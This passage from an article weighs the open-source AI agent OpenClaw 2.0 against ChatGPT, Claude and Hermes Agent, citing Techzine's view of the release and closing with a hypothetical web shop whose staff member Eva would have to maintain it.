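A fall in searches doesn't prove that companies have lost interest. People search for a new program when they first hear of it and may stop once they have installed it. Companies may also prefer software that changes less and that fewer people are experimenting with. A stronger reason to doubt their interest in OpenClaw is that they can now get similar abilities elsewhere.

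Techzine argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have copied what made OpenClaw special, and that their versions are easier to use, quicker to set up and cheaper than OpenClaw with paid API access. A company may already have a contract with one of them, so its lawyers have less to check. Techzine also finds it ironic that OpenClaw, which became popular by taking AI out of the chat window, now looks more like ChatGPT.

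Version 2.0 weakens the argument about cost, because its setup can reuse an existing ChatGPT or Claude subscription. But this helps individuals more than teams, because people on a shared Gateway can't connect Claude subscriptions as their personal accounts, and the company still needs someone to maintain the server.

OpenClaw also faces strong competition from other open-source agents. Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, appeared after OpenClaw and had 239,000 stars by the 2.0 release, about 62% of OpenClaw's total. OpenClaw's developers evidently take it seriously, since one of their "Why OpenClaw" pages compares the two. Companies that want open code and their own server now have an alternative to OpenClaw.

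Techzine called the features of 2.0 too conservative to bring a comeback, which is a little harsh on shared sessions. They could matter to a team that passes long tasks between people, though someone who only wants an agent to sort their own email gains nothing from them.

Whether OpenClaw suits the web shop depends largely on Eva, who would have to test upgrades, watch the spending and deal with Gateway outages. If Ana, Ben and Chen each want help with email and documents, subscriptions to ChatGPT or Claude would probably take less of her time. OpenClaw is more attractive if they often hand work to each other, want to switch between models and prefer to keep the transcripts on their own server.
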